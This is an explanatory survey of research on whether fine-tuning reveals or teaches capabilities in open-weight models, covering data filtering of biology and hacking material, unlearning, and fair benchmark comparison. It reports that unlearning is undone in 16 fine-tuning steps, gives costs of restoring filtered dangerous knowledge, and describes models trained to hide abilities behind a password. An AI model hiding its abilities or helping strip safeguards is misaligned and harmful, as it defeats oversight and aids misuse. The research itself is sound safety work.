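The two kinds of ability should also respond differently to more data. In one toy model that Donoway and colleagues analyse, a task consists of many separate facts, each of which the model must see at least once. The table compares a 100-fact task of this kind with the latent ability that needed one example. It assumes that learning a fact removes 1 bit of loss from every later question about it.

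| Training examples | Latent ability: EDL per example | Absent ability: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 180 | 0.01 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.002 bits | 0.10 bits |

The figure falls from the start for the latent ability, because later examples add nothing, but it rises at first for the absent one. After ten examples the model still doesn't know most of the facts, so its final loss is only slightly below its early losses. The figure peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact, then falls as the examples begin to repeat what the model already knows. A researcher with a modest amount of data could look for the early rise and infer from it that the model was learning something new.

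### Testing the prediction

In *Bits That Count* (2026), a companion paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Donoway and colleagues found that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of the performance a model could reach. The paper covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the small model TinyStories-1B.

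This could be circular. If researchers call an ability latent because it took few bits to obtain, they can't then discover that latent abilities take few bits. One control avoids this problem by teaching the model a relevant skill in advance, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measuring how much information the target task requires. Advance teaching reduced the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the early rise in EDL per example became a steady fall. The researchers knew which abilities the model had because they had taught them, and they compared the information required on the same task. This is the best evidence that the amount of information needed depends on whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it.

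Another control used shuffled answers, so there was nothing to learn from them. EDL dropped nearly to zero, as it should if it measures what a model learns about the task rather than how long it trains.

The researchers also trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people often train instead of the whole model. When the task drew on a latent ability, adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. When the task was new to the model, the limit was above 1 bit per parameter. The ratio between teaching and revealing is therefore smaller in parameters than in bits. Suppose an ability takes 1,000 bits to reveal in one model and 1,000,000 bits to teach to another, a thousandfold difference. At 0.1 bits per parameter, revealing it needs 10,000 parameters, and at 1 bit per parameter, teaching it needs 1,000,000, which is only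 a hundredfold difference. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the limits yet.

The experiments used only harmless tasks and models much smaller than the largest open-weight ones. Science questions with known answers are also easier to learn from than the laboratory troubleshooting on which gpt-oss did badly. The experiments make it likely that revealing a dangerous ability also takes less information than teaching one, but they don't show how much less.

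### What a count of bits leaves out

The formula assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, and that training doesn't on average make the model worse at the task. If it does, EDL can be negative. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models need a fixed method. For example, a lower learning rate can raise EDL by making the loss fall more slowly, even if the final loss is the same. The definition covers only training on examples, so it doesn't yet apply to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs more work.

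Many tasks also require answers in a particular format, which a model learns quickly. Its score then rises early, which can look like fine-tuning revealing a latent ability even if the model hasn't begun to learn how to solve the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

An average can also hide a rare but important skill. If learning a rule lowers the loss by 3 bits on 1% of questions and doesn't change it on the rest, the average loss falls by only 0.03 bits. In a long laboratory procedure, those questions might cover the step where most novices fail.

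For the cost argument, though, EDL's biggest omission is the price of obtaining the information. EDL would be the same whether a thousand bits came from a free public dataset or from months of experiments by specialists. It also leaves out the computing power used and the skill needed to set up the training. EDL is best understood as one component of cost, and it is a guide to the other components only where they rise and fall with it.

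### Behaviours within reach

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score, which is closer to what one person would have to send another. The program can contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, which makes the three methods comparable. No procedure can find the shortest program for certain, so any working program gives only an upper limit on that length. In tests on maths, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

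This length excludes the work of finding the program, so it describes the effort required of someone who downloads a finished modification better than the effort required of the team that made it.

The results also weaken the link between where an ability comes from and how much information it takes to bring out. Models that had only been pretrained could reach strong performance, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Further training by the developer shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, and declined to choose one.

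Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically do. They call the set of behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training its "accessible support". Training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that adds behaviours to the set is creation. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the training uses examples or rewards. Examples from a stronger model can teach a weaker one behaviours it would never have produced, and rewards can simply make an occasional success more common.

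Li and Liu describe training by reward with a formula. Let *p*(*y*) be the original model's probability of giving response *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward for it. The ideal result of training is then:

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

Here *q*(*y*) is the new probability, *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each response's original probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

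Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *β* at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of success by about 148, and the success rate rises from 0.1% to 13%. With *β* at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the rate rises to 96%. The rate passes 50% when *β* falls below about 0.145. The original model already had a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, but on a test that allows only one attempt, the improvement would look like a new ability.

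Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, which run from elicitation to creation.

| Regime | What the original model does | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour readily | Make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find in many attempts | Pick out the successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Rarely gets through the chain of unlikely steps that leads to it | Add search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
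| Unsupported | Never produces it | Bring in new information, for example by further pretraining |

Li and Liu argue for these categories without running experiments, and they offer no single way to measure accessible support. Language models assign almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so whether a behaviour is within reach depends on how many attempts count as practical.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on invented, algebra-like puzzles with a single step, then tested them on puzzles with two to five steps. Training lasted only 100 training steps and used problems that a computer can generate and mark automatically. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, meaning that the model now succeeded at least one time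 in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that small improvements multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define a capability by whether the model can solve a problem within a limited number of attempts. But even before training, at 0.24% per attempt, the model has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,000. Whether someone says that training created the ability or revealed it therefore probably depends on how many attempts they can make.

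A budget-relative definition therefore builds cost into the distinction. If "latent" means "within reach for a given sum", latent abilities are by definition affordable at that budget, and the label can add nothing to a measured cost. Whether an ability's origin predicts its cost is an open question only if origin is defined some other way, such as by whether the model learned the ability in pretraining. The control with advance teaching used a historical definition of this kind, so its result could have been the opposite.

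### Predicting a cost before anyone has paid it

A defender of the cost argument can accept all these results and still say that, once the cost is known, it is redundant to label the capability "revealed" or "conferred". EDL can't replace measuring the cost, because calculating EDL requires running the training.

A release decision nearly always depends on how many resources it would take to bring out a capability, which nobody has fully measured, because the developer tests with a limited budget and has to guess what someone with more money, better data or another two years will achieve. Donoway and colleagues argue that a safety case, the developer's argument that a release is acceptably safe, should treat a model that needs a small dataset differently from one that needs a large dataset, even if both take the same computing power and reach the same performance.

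Suppose testers spend $10,000 trying to fine-tune a dangerous ability into each of two models, and fail both times. The first model's pretraining text covered the subject in depth, while the second's contained almost nothing on it. The forecasts for the two models should differ, even though the test results are the same. With the first model, the testers may well have used the wrong method, and a better one might succeed for very little money. With the second, anyone who succeeds will probably have to supply the missing knowledge, so the cost of collecting it gives a rough idea of who could succeed. Knowing whether an ability would probably come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data also helps testers decide where to spend a limited budget.

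Some evidence about whether a model already had an ability is also evidence about how much fine-tuning the ability will need. If a model already succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, that success rate predicts how easily training will make it reliable, and calling the ability "latent" adds no information. The contents of the pretraining text, by contrast, are facts about the model's history. A developer can check them before any fine-tuning, and they help to forecast how much will be needed, though they don't measure it directly.

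The forecast can be wrong in either direction. Teaching an ability takes little effort when the training data is public or easy to generate, as it was for the arithmetic in *Nothing from Something* and the puzzles of Wang and colleagues. Anyone can then use a small, free dataset to give a model an ability it lacked.

Revealing an ability can be hard when nobody knows what to look for. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have in many cases drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied the problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Someone who has the password can use the ability without any fine-tuning. For someone who doesn't, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability, but fine-tuning was less reliable when good demonstrations were lacking.

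Training by reward has a similar problem. The formula under which a 0.1% success rate rises to 96% applies only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. A computer can check a maths answer instantly, but checking a laboratory procedure may mean carrying it out. An adversary who can't do that may find it harder to bring out an ability the model already has than to teach it a well-documented one.

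The distinction between revealing and teaching an ability is most useful for estimating how much fine-tuning is needed when the developer knows for certain which one applies. The surest way to know is to remove a subject from the pretraining text and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to teach it back.

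## Models trained without dangerous material

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full text and the others on text from which they had removed most of the biology relevant to biological weapons. An adversary who wants that knowledge from a filtered model has to add it, so filtering improves safety only if conferring an ability is harder than revealing one.

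### Removing the biology

The filter first searched for telltale terms that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents, and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In the main pretraining text, the researchers discarded every flagged document, including harmless ones, which removed about 8% of the total. For one version of the model, they also ran a small classifier over the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, and it cleared nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

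The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological threats. It does not test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension did not noticeably suffer.

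The unfiltered model had only a modest capability for filtering to remove. The researchers stopped training it once it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and used the rest of their computing budget on the filtered models. A much larger model might work out more from the harmless text that remains, a possibility that Casper and colleagues list among the open problems of data filtering.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

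To test what an adversary could do, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over about 10,000 parameter updates. The papers came from the collection used to build the filter's word list, so the data was nearly ideal for an adversary. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

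It is less clear how much protection was left at the end. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. Either way, 305 million tokens is not much text, about one 1,800th of the models' pretraining data.

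The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, but the models with suppressed knowledge quickly began answering them again. General encyclopedia text can't have taught those models much specialist biology, so they must have had the knowledge already. This is about the clearest evidence available that suppressing an ability produces a different model from leaving it out, even if the two score the same at release.

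Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that suppression holds up poorly. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model, to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. They then attacked each unlearned model in several ways, including fine-tuning. After the most effective attack on each model's weights or internal activity, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but unlearning had damaged it so badly that it struggled to write fluently. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods.

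The two studies used different models and training settings, so 10,000 steps against 16 is only a rough comparison. The difference is still very large, and it is in the direction Donoway and colleagues predict from how much information each kind of training has to supply.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack takes close to ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. At the same price per step, 16 steps would cost eight cents. Filtering therefore made the knowledge hundreds of times more expensive to obtain, but almost anyone could still afford it. The estimate assumes that the adversary already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

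### Information supplied in the prompt

An adversary may not need to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts, but could still read and reason about a text that contained them. A model with a search tool could presumably find such texts.

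The researchers point out that the model adds little in such cases, because the user could have run the same search. That is fair when the fact appears in one abstract. It is less reassuring when the user has 50 papers and can't understand them, because the model may be more useful for explaining the papers than for finding them.

Circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, worked better here. It stopped models from using the abstracts and could be combined with filtering. But no defence tested held up when models were fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied.

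They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by training models on biology papers rewritten to be full of errors. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to use cues in the questions. If so, some of the recovery from other fine-tuning may also reflect better test-taking, and the knowledge itself may be harder to restore than it appears from the scores.

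### The price of missing data

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained protein models of the ESM-2 type, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on a set without viral ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* had no such controlled comparison for gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved.

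Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, mainly because larger unfiltered models were much better at predicting viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed the gap. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

Restoring the ability also cost more in larger models. They learned more from each step, but they had further to catch up, and each step took more computing. Even if the number of tokens needed stopped growing, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need roughly 1,000 times as much computing, which at these prices is up to $79,000. This is a long extrapolation from small protein models, but it suggests that filtering may protect the largest models more than the $79 figure implies.

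These prices cover computing but not the cost of finding and preparing the data. The researchers consider that omission reasonable for proteins because most of the sequences are public, but for other subjects, data could be the main expense. When they filtered only some groups of viruses out of the training data, the models did worse mostly on those groups, and knowledge of other viruses did not make up for the loss. An adversary who can't get the relevant data therefore can't compensate by renting more GPUs. The researchers see this as a reason to control access to the most dangerous data as well as to models.

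Maiwald and colleagues gave the restored model and the unfiltered one the same further training, on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. On held-out measurements, the two models' correlations with the laboratory results differed by no more than 0.005. An adversary who has to add the missing data therefore ends up with much the same model as one who starts with an unfiltered model.

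### Evo 2 and the excluded viruses

Evo 2 is a family of open-weight models that predict DNA sequences. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They found that the resulting models were poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, which looked like evidence that the models lacked this knowledge. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*.

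Fine-tuning easily restored some of what the developers had excluded. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses but held back one species. After less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted the unseen species about as well as harmless DNA of the kind it had trained on. Transfer between more distant relatives was much weaker. When the researchers held back a whole genus, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sequence, fell by about 20% in one experiment and did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps in another.

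The dispute concerns Evo 2's predictions about mutations. About 29 GPU-hours of fine-tuning raised the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. But Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula (a linear probe) to the model's internal activity. They concluded that the model already had the knowledge. If they are right, excluding dangerous material from training hid the ability rather than prevented it, and an adversary only has to reveal it.

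Their own control makes this less certain. They fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better, which puts Llama at about 0.10, or two thirds of Evo 2's score. Much of the probe's success therefore probably comes from information added by the probe itself, which was fitted to 5,600 laboratory measurements. The rest might come from Evo 2's knowledge of viruses, or from general knowledge of genes that also applies to viruses.

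A version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded genomes would help settle the matter, but Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well it would have performed. Wei and colleagues instead compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, a weak baseline because it performs poorly on viral proteins. They describe the correlations as modest and say Evo 2's abilities are not readily exploitable for harm.

The protein experiments suggest that both sides may be partly right. Maiwald and colleagues also trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before that model received the same training. With the training, the unfiltered model also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead. Filtering had removed virus-specific information but couldn't remove what the model could work out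 from other proteins.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking depends heavily on general skill, because someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already has some of the skill needed to attack it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to useful ones. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published some of the first figures from a leading open-weight model.

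Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that while Moonshot was preparing to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training. Moonshot had not intended this, and traced the rise to security material mixed into the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

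It then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

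K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over its predecessor, Kimi K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts. So about five sixths of the improvement remained after the material that seemed most responsible for it was removed. Kimi K3 was already a strong starting point. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities in June 2026.

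General skill is a likely explanation. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking tasks came from general weaknesses, which training on ordinary programming can correct. But better general training may also have brought out security knowledge from pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training each model from scratch, which would be extremely expensive for a model of nearly three trillion parameters.

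The cut was small, but it left K3.1 Pro 4.7 points behind DeepSeek's open model, which people could already download. With the security material, K3.1 Pro would have been 4.8 points ahead. According to Maier, Moonshot said its open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability and should stay behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By the company's own figures, the released version meets that aim.

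The aim also has to be met after someone fine-tunes the model, and no published test seems to show how quickly fine-tuning restores the missing 9.5 points. Public security material is plentiful, and a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked, so the data may be cheap, but training such a large model is expensive. Moonshot is in the best position to run this test because it has the version trained with the security material for comparison.

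### Whom the added cost stops

The table compares the cases by the computing needed to restore the ability. The Evo 2 figure uses Maiwald and colleagues' assumed price of $4 per H100-hour.

| Model | How the developer withheld the ability | What brought it back | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Unlearning after training | 16 steps of fine-tuning | Cents |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion | Filtered pretraining text | Up to 10,000 steps on biology papers | About $50, if recovery was complete |
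| ESM-2, 3 billion | Filtered pretraining proteins | Fine-tuning on the missing proteins | $47 to $79 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | Excluded viral genomes | 2,000 steps on viral genomes, for mutation effects | About $116 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly 3 trillion | Removed security material from later training | No published test | Unknown |

Filtering works best against people who only type prompts. A prompt can get around a refusal, but it can't extract a fact the model never learned. Filtering also works against people who fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose and might otherwise restore a suppressed ability by accident. It should slow down anyone who understands biology but has never trained a model, or who can train models but doesn't know which data to collect.

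Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does little against someone who has that material, the skill and $100. A state or a well-funded group will hardly notice the added cost for any model in the table whose cost is known. Filtering may stop them only if the material is scarce, such as unpublished laboratory results. It also doesn't stop anyone who already has the right documents from asking a model to explain them.

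The prices in the table support the argument that an ability's origin makes no difference to risk. Although conferring the ability costs far more than revealing it, few serious adversaries could afford eight cents but not $100. The need to confer the ability would exclude many more people if restoring it in a very large model cost tens of thousands of dollars, or if the data were hard to get.

### One person pays and everyone downloads

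Even people who can't restore a filtered capability themselves can use a restored model once somebody else publishes one. People already share harmful modifications of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

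Whether sharing a restored model cancels the benefit of filtering depends on how many people can afford to restore the ability. Suppose each person who could do it has an independent 1% chance of publishing the result. Publication is then practically certain if 1,000 people could do it, but the chance is only about 10% if ten could. A higher cost therefore also reduces the risk from people who could never have paid it, because fewer people could publish a restored model for them to use. If restoring the ability costs $50 to $100, the group who could do it is probably large, and sharing would remove most of the benefit of filtering. If it costs several million dollars, the group would be small, and its members might have reasons to keep the result to themselves.

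Virologists have a legitimate use for a model that understands viruses, and a laboratory that restores the missing knowledge might share the weights, as scientists do with other tools. METR had a similar worry about gpt-oss, but here filtering creates the demand for restored models. However, Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models and then withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code.

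When a more capable filtered model is released, someone has to fine-tune it separately, and a larger model will probably cost more to fine-tune. But the training data can be reused. If the first person to restore a model publishes a well-prepared dataset, everyone after them can skip what may be the hardest part of the work and pay only for computing.

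## Comparing models before and after equal training

Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash without fine-tuning either model for the test, and DeepSeek's model did slightly better. But anyone who downloads the models can train them further, which might change their ranking. An evaluator can compare open-weight models as released, after the same fine-tuning, or after the best fine-tuning anyone can find for each.

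The choice can change the ranking. Suppose three models take a test of specialist knowledge, with these invented scores:

| Model | As released | After the same fine-tuning | After the best fine-tuning found for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| B | 45% | 70% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 55% | 80% |

Model A leads at first because its developer trained it on many questions in the test's format. Model B has more knowledge of the subject but was trained on few such questions, so a little training on them puts it ahead. Model C is much larger and beats both, but only with more data and different training settings.

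Someone who plans to use a model unmodified would do best with A. An adversary with a standard dataset and little skill would get most from B, and a skilled team with a larger budget would get most from C. The last column is closest to the worst case, but nobody can be sure they have found the best fine-tuning. Equal fine-tuning is easier to carry out and check. OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, so it neither fine-tuned the models equally nor looked for the best fine-tuning for each.

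### Training on the test task

The case for equal training came from the difficulty of comparing models' leaderboard scores. One cause is what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of how a model will be tested to decide how to train it. A developer might add question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best test scores. Unlike training on the test's actual questions, this isn't cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare.

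The researchers tested 56 models that had only been pretrained, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began describing such practices in their technical reports. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on the maths test GSM8K.

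They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, they used 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the newer models' lead. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, which put them about 9 points ahead of the other older models on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the difference. They also took two tests on which newer models had no advantage and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions. The newer models then scored higher than the older ones, which suggests that they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, not that they had memorised MMLU's answers.

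Equal training did not saturate the tests. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and scores tracked compute more closely than before. But it is unclear whether the training revealed abilities or conferred them. Learning to pick an answer from a list probably reveals knowledge that a model already has. The models also went through 200 million tokens of maths data three times, however, and some of the older ones may have learned maths they did not know. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of biology papers to try to restore missing knowledge to their filtered models.

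### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this correction into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks (standard tests) covering language, common sense, science, maths and medicine. Before testing on each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same data, up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set, going through it five times. They tried three learning rates for each model and kept the version that did best on separate questions.

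The researchers wanted to know whether different benchmarks would put the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in the opposite order)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised the average τ only to 0.61.

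The models' order after fine-tuning probably reflects something they already had from pretraining, rather than an effect of the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning the models, the researchers measured how well each one predicted new text from 2025. Among models that had only been pretrained, their ranking on this measure agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Among models that developers had also trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

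Much of the agreement comes from differences in model size. After equal training, larger models usually do better on everything, so benchmarks consistently rank a model with 14 billion parameters above one with 70 million. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, equal training raised the average τ only from 0.19 to 0.28. At 0.28, two benchmarks would still rank more than a third of model pairs in opposite orders. The method is therefore much less useful for deciding whether a new release is more capable than an existing model of similar size, which is often what an assessment of marginal risk requires.

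Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than 20% of the models failed to improve after fine-tuning. This omission may make the method look more reliable than it is. They did not test dangerous capabilities, and their largest models were about 1/200th the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Equal training might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models developers as players in a game, each deciding how to train for a benchmark. With current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing its choice. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank in order of their underlying quality.

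### The choice of training data

Even when every model gets the same training data, the choice of data can affect the comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. A difference that large could easily change which of two similar models scores higher.

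One proposed method needs almost no outside data. It starts with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards the attempts that match its most common answer. Training never uses the correct answers to these questions, so it should mostly reveal abilities and confer few new ones.

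Various teams had fine-tuned a Qwen maths model for reasoning, and their versions beat the original by an average of 27 points on MATH500. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same training, the lead almost vanished. Most of the teams' fine-tuning had apparently helped the models show an ability that the original already had. Only a version trained on a stronger model's outputs kept a consistent lead, probably because those outputs taught it something new.

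The size of the change is uncertain, because the scores before the extra training came from other papers, whose test settings may have differed. But the method also raised one medical model's score from 69% to 86% on a test of diagnosis from patient records. Scores for models as released can therefore greatly understate how much specialist knowledge they contain.

The method can fail when a model's most common answer is wrong. Without the initial example, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. Wang and Heckel say their method is also poorly suited to writing code, where agreement between attempts is not a reliable sign of correctness. For the same reason, the method would probably be a poor way to compare hacking ability.

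### What a model can do if it "tries"

These experiments assume that a model can have an ability its score doesn't show. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a conditional analysis of what having an ability means. On this analysis, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the output. A model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions.

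One way to check whether a model can add is to change the question. If it answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that has been told to output 57 whatever the question would also get the original question right, but its answer would not be evidence that it can add.

A refusal doesn't count as trying, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin think safety training usually changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, but not how likely it is to succeed when it tries. This matches what happened with gpt-oss, which began answering questions about biological threats when OpenAI removed its refusals.

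The definition also affects what counts as a fair comparison. Giving two models the same prompt can be unfair because the wording might suit one better. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, even if that means using different prompts. The requirement that the model be trying rules out prompts that simply contain the answer.

They treat fine-tuning differently because they identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so changing the parameters produces a new model. On this view, the scores in the train-before-test experiments belong to 1,464 new models, one for each combination of original model and benchmark. But they add that if fine-tuning takes very little computing power compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The amount of computing power needed might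 even measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

That evidence can mislead, because cheap fine-tuning can also confer an ability, as it did with the number zero in *Nothing from Something*.

The definition helps in deciding what to say about a released model, but is less useful for judging the risk of releasing it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and leave the latter to other work. The risk from open weights depends on what a person can do with the model, whether or not philosophers count a modified model as the same one.

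### How far open models trail closed ones

Comparisons between open and closed models mostly use scores for models as released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

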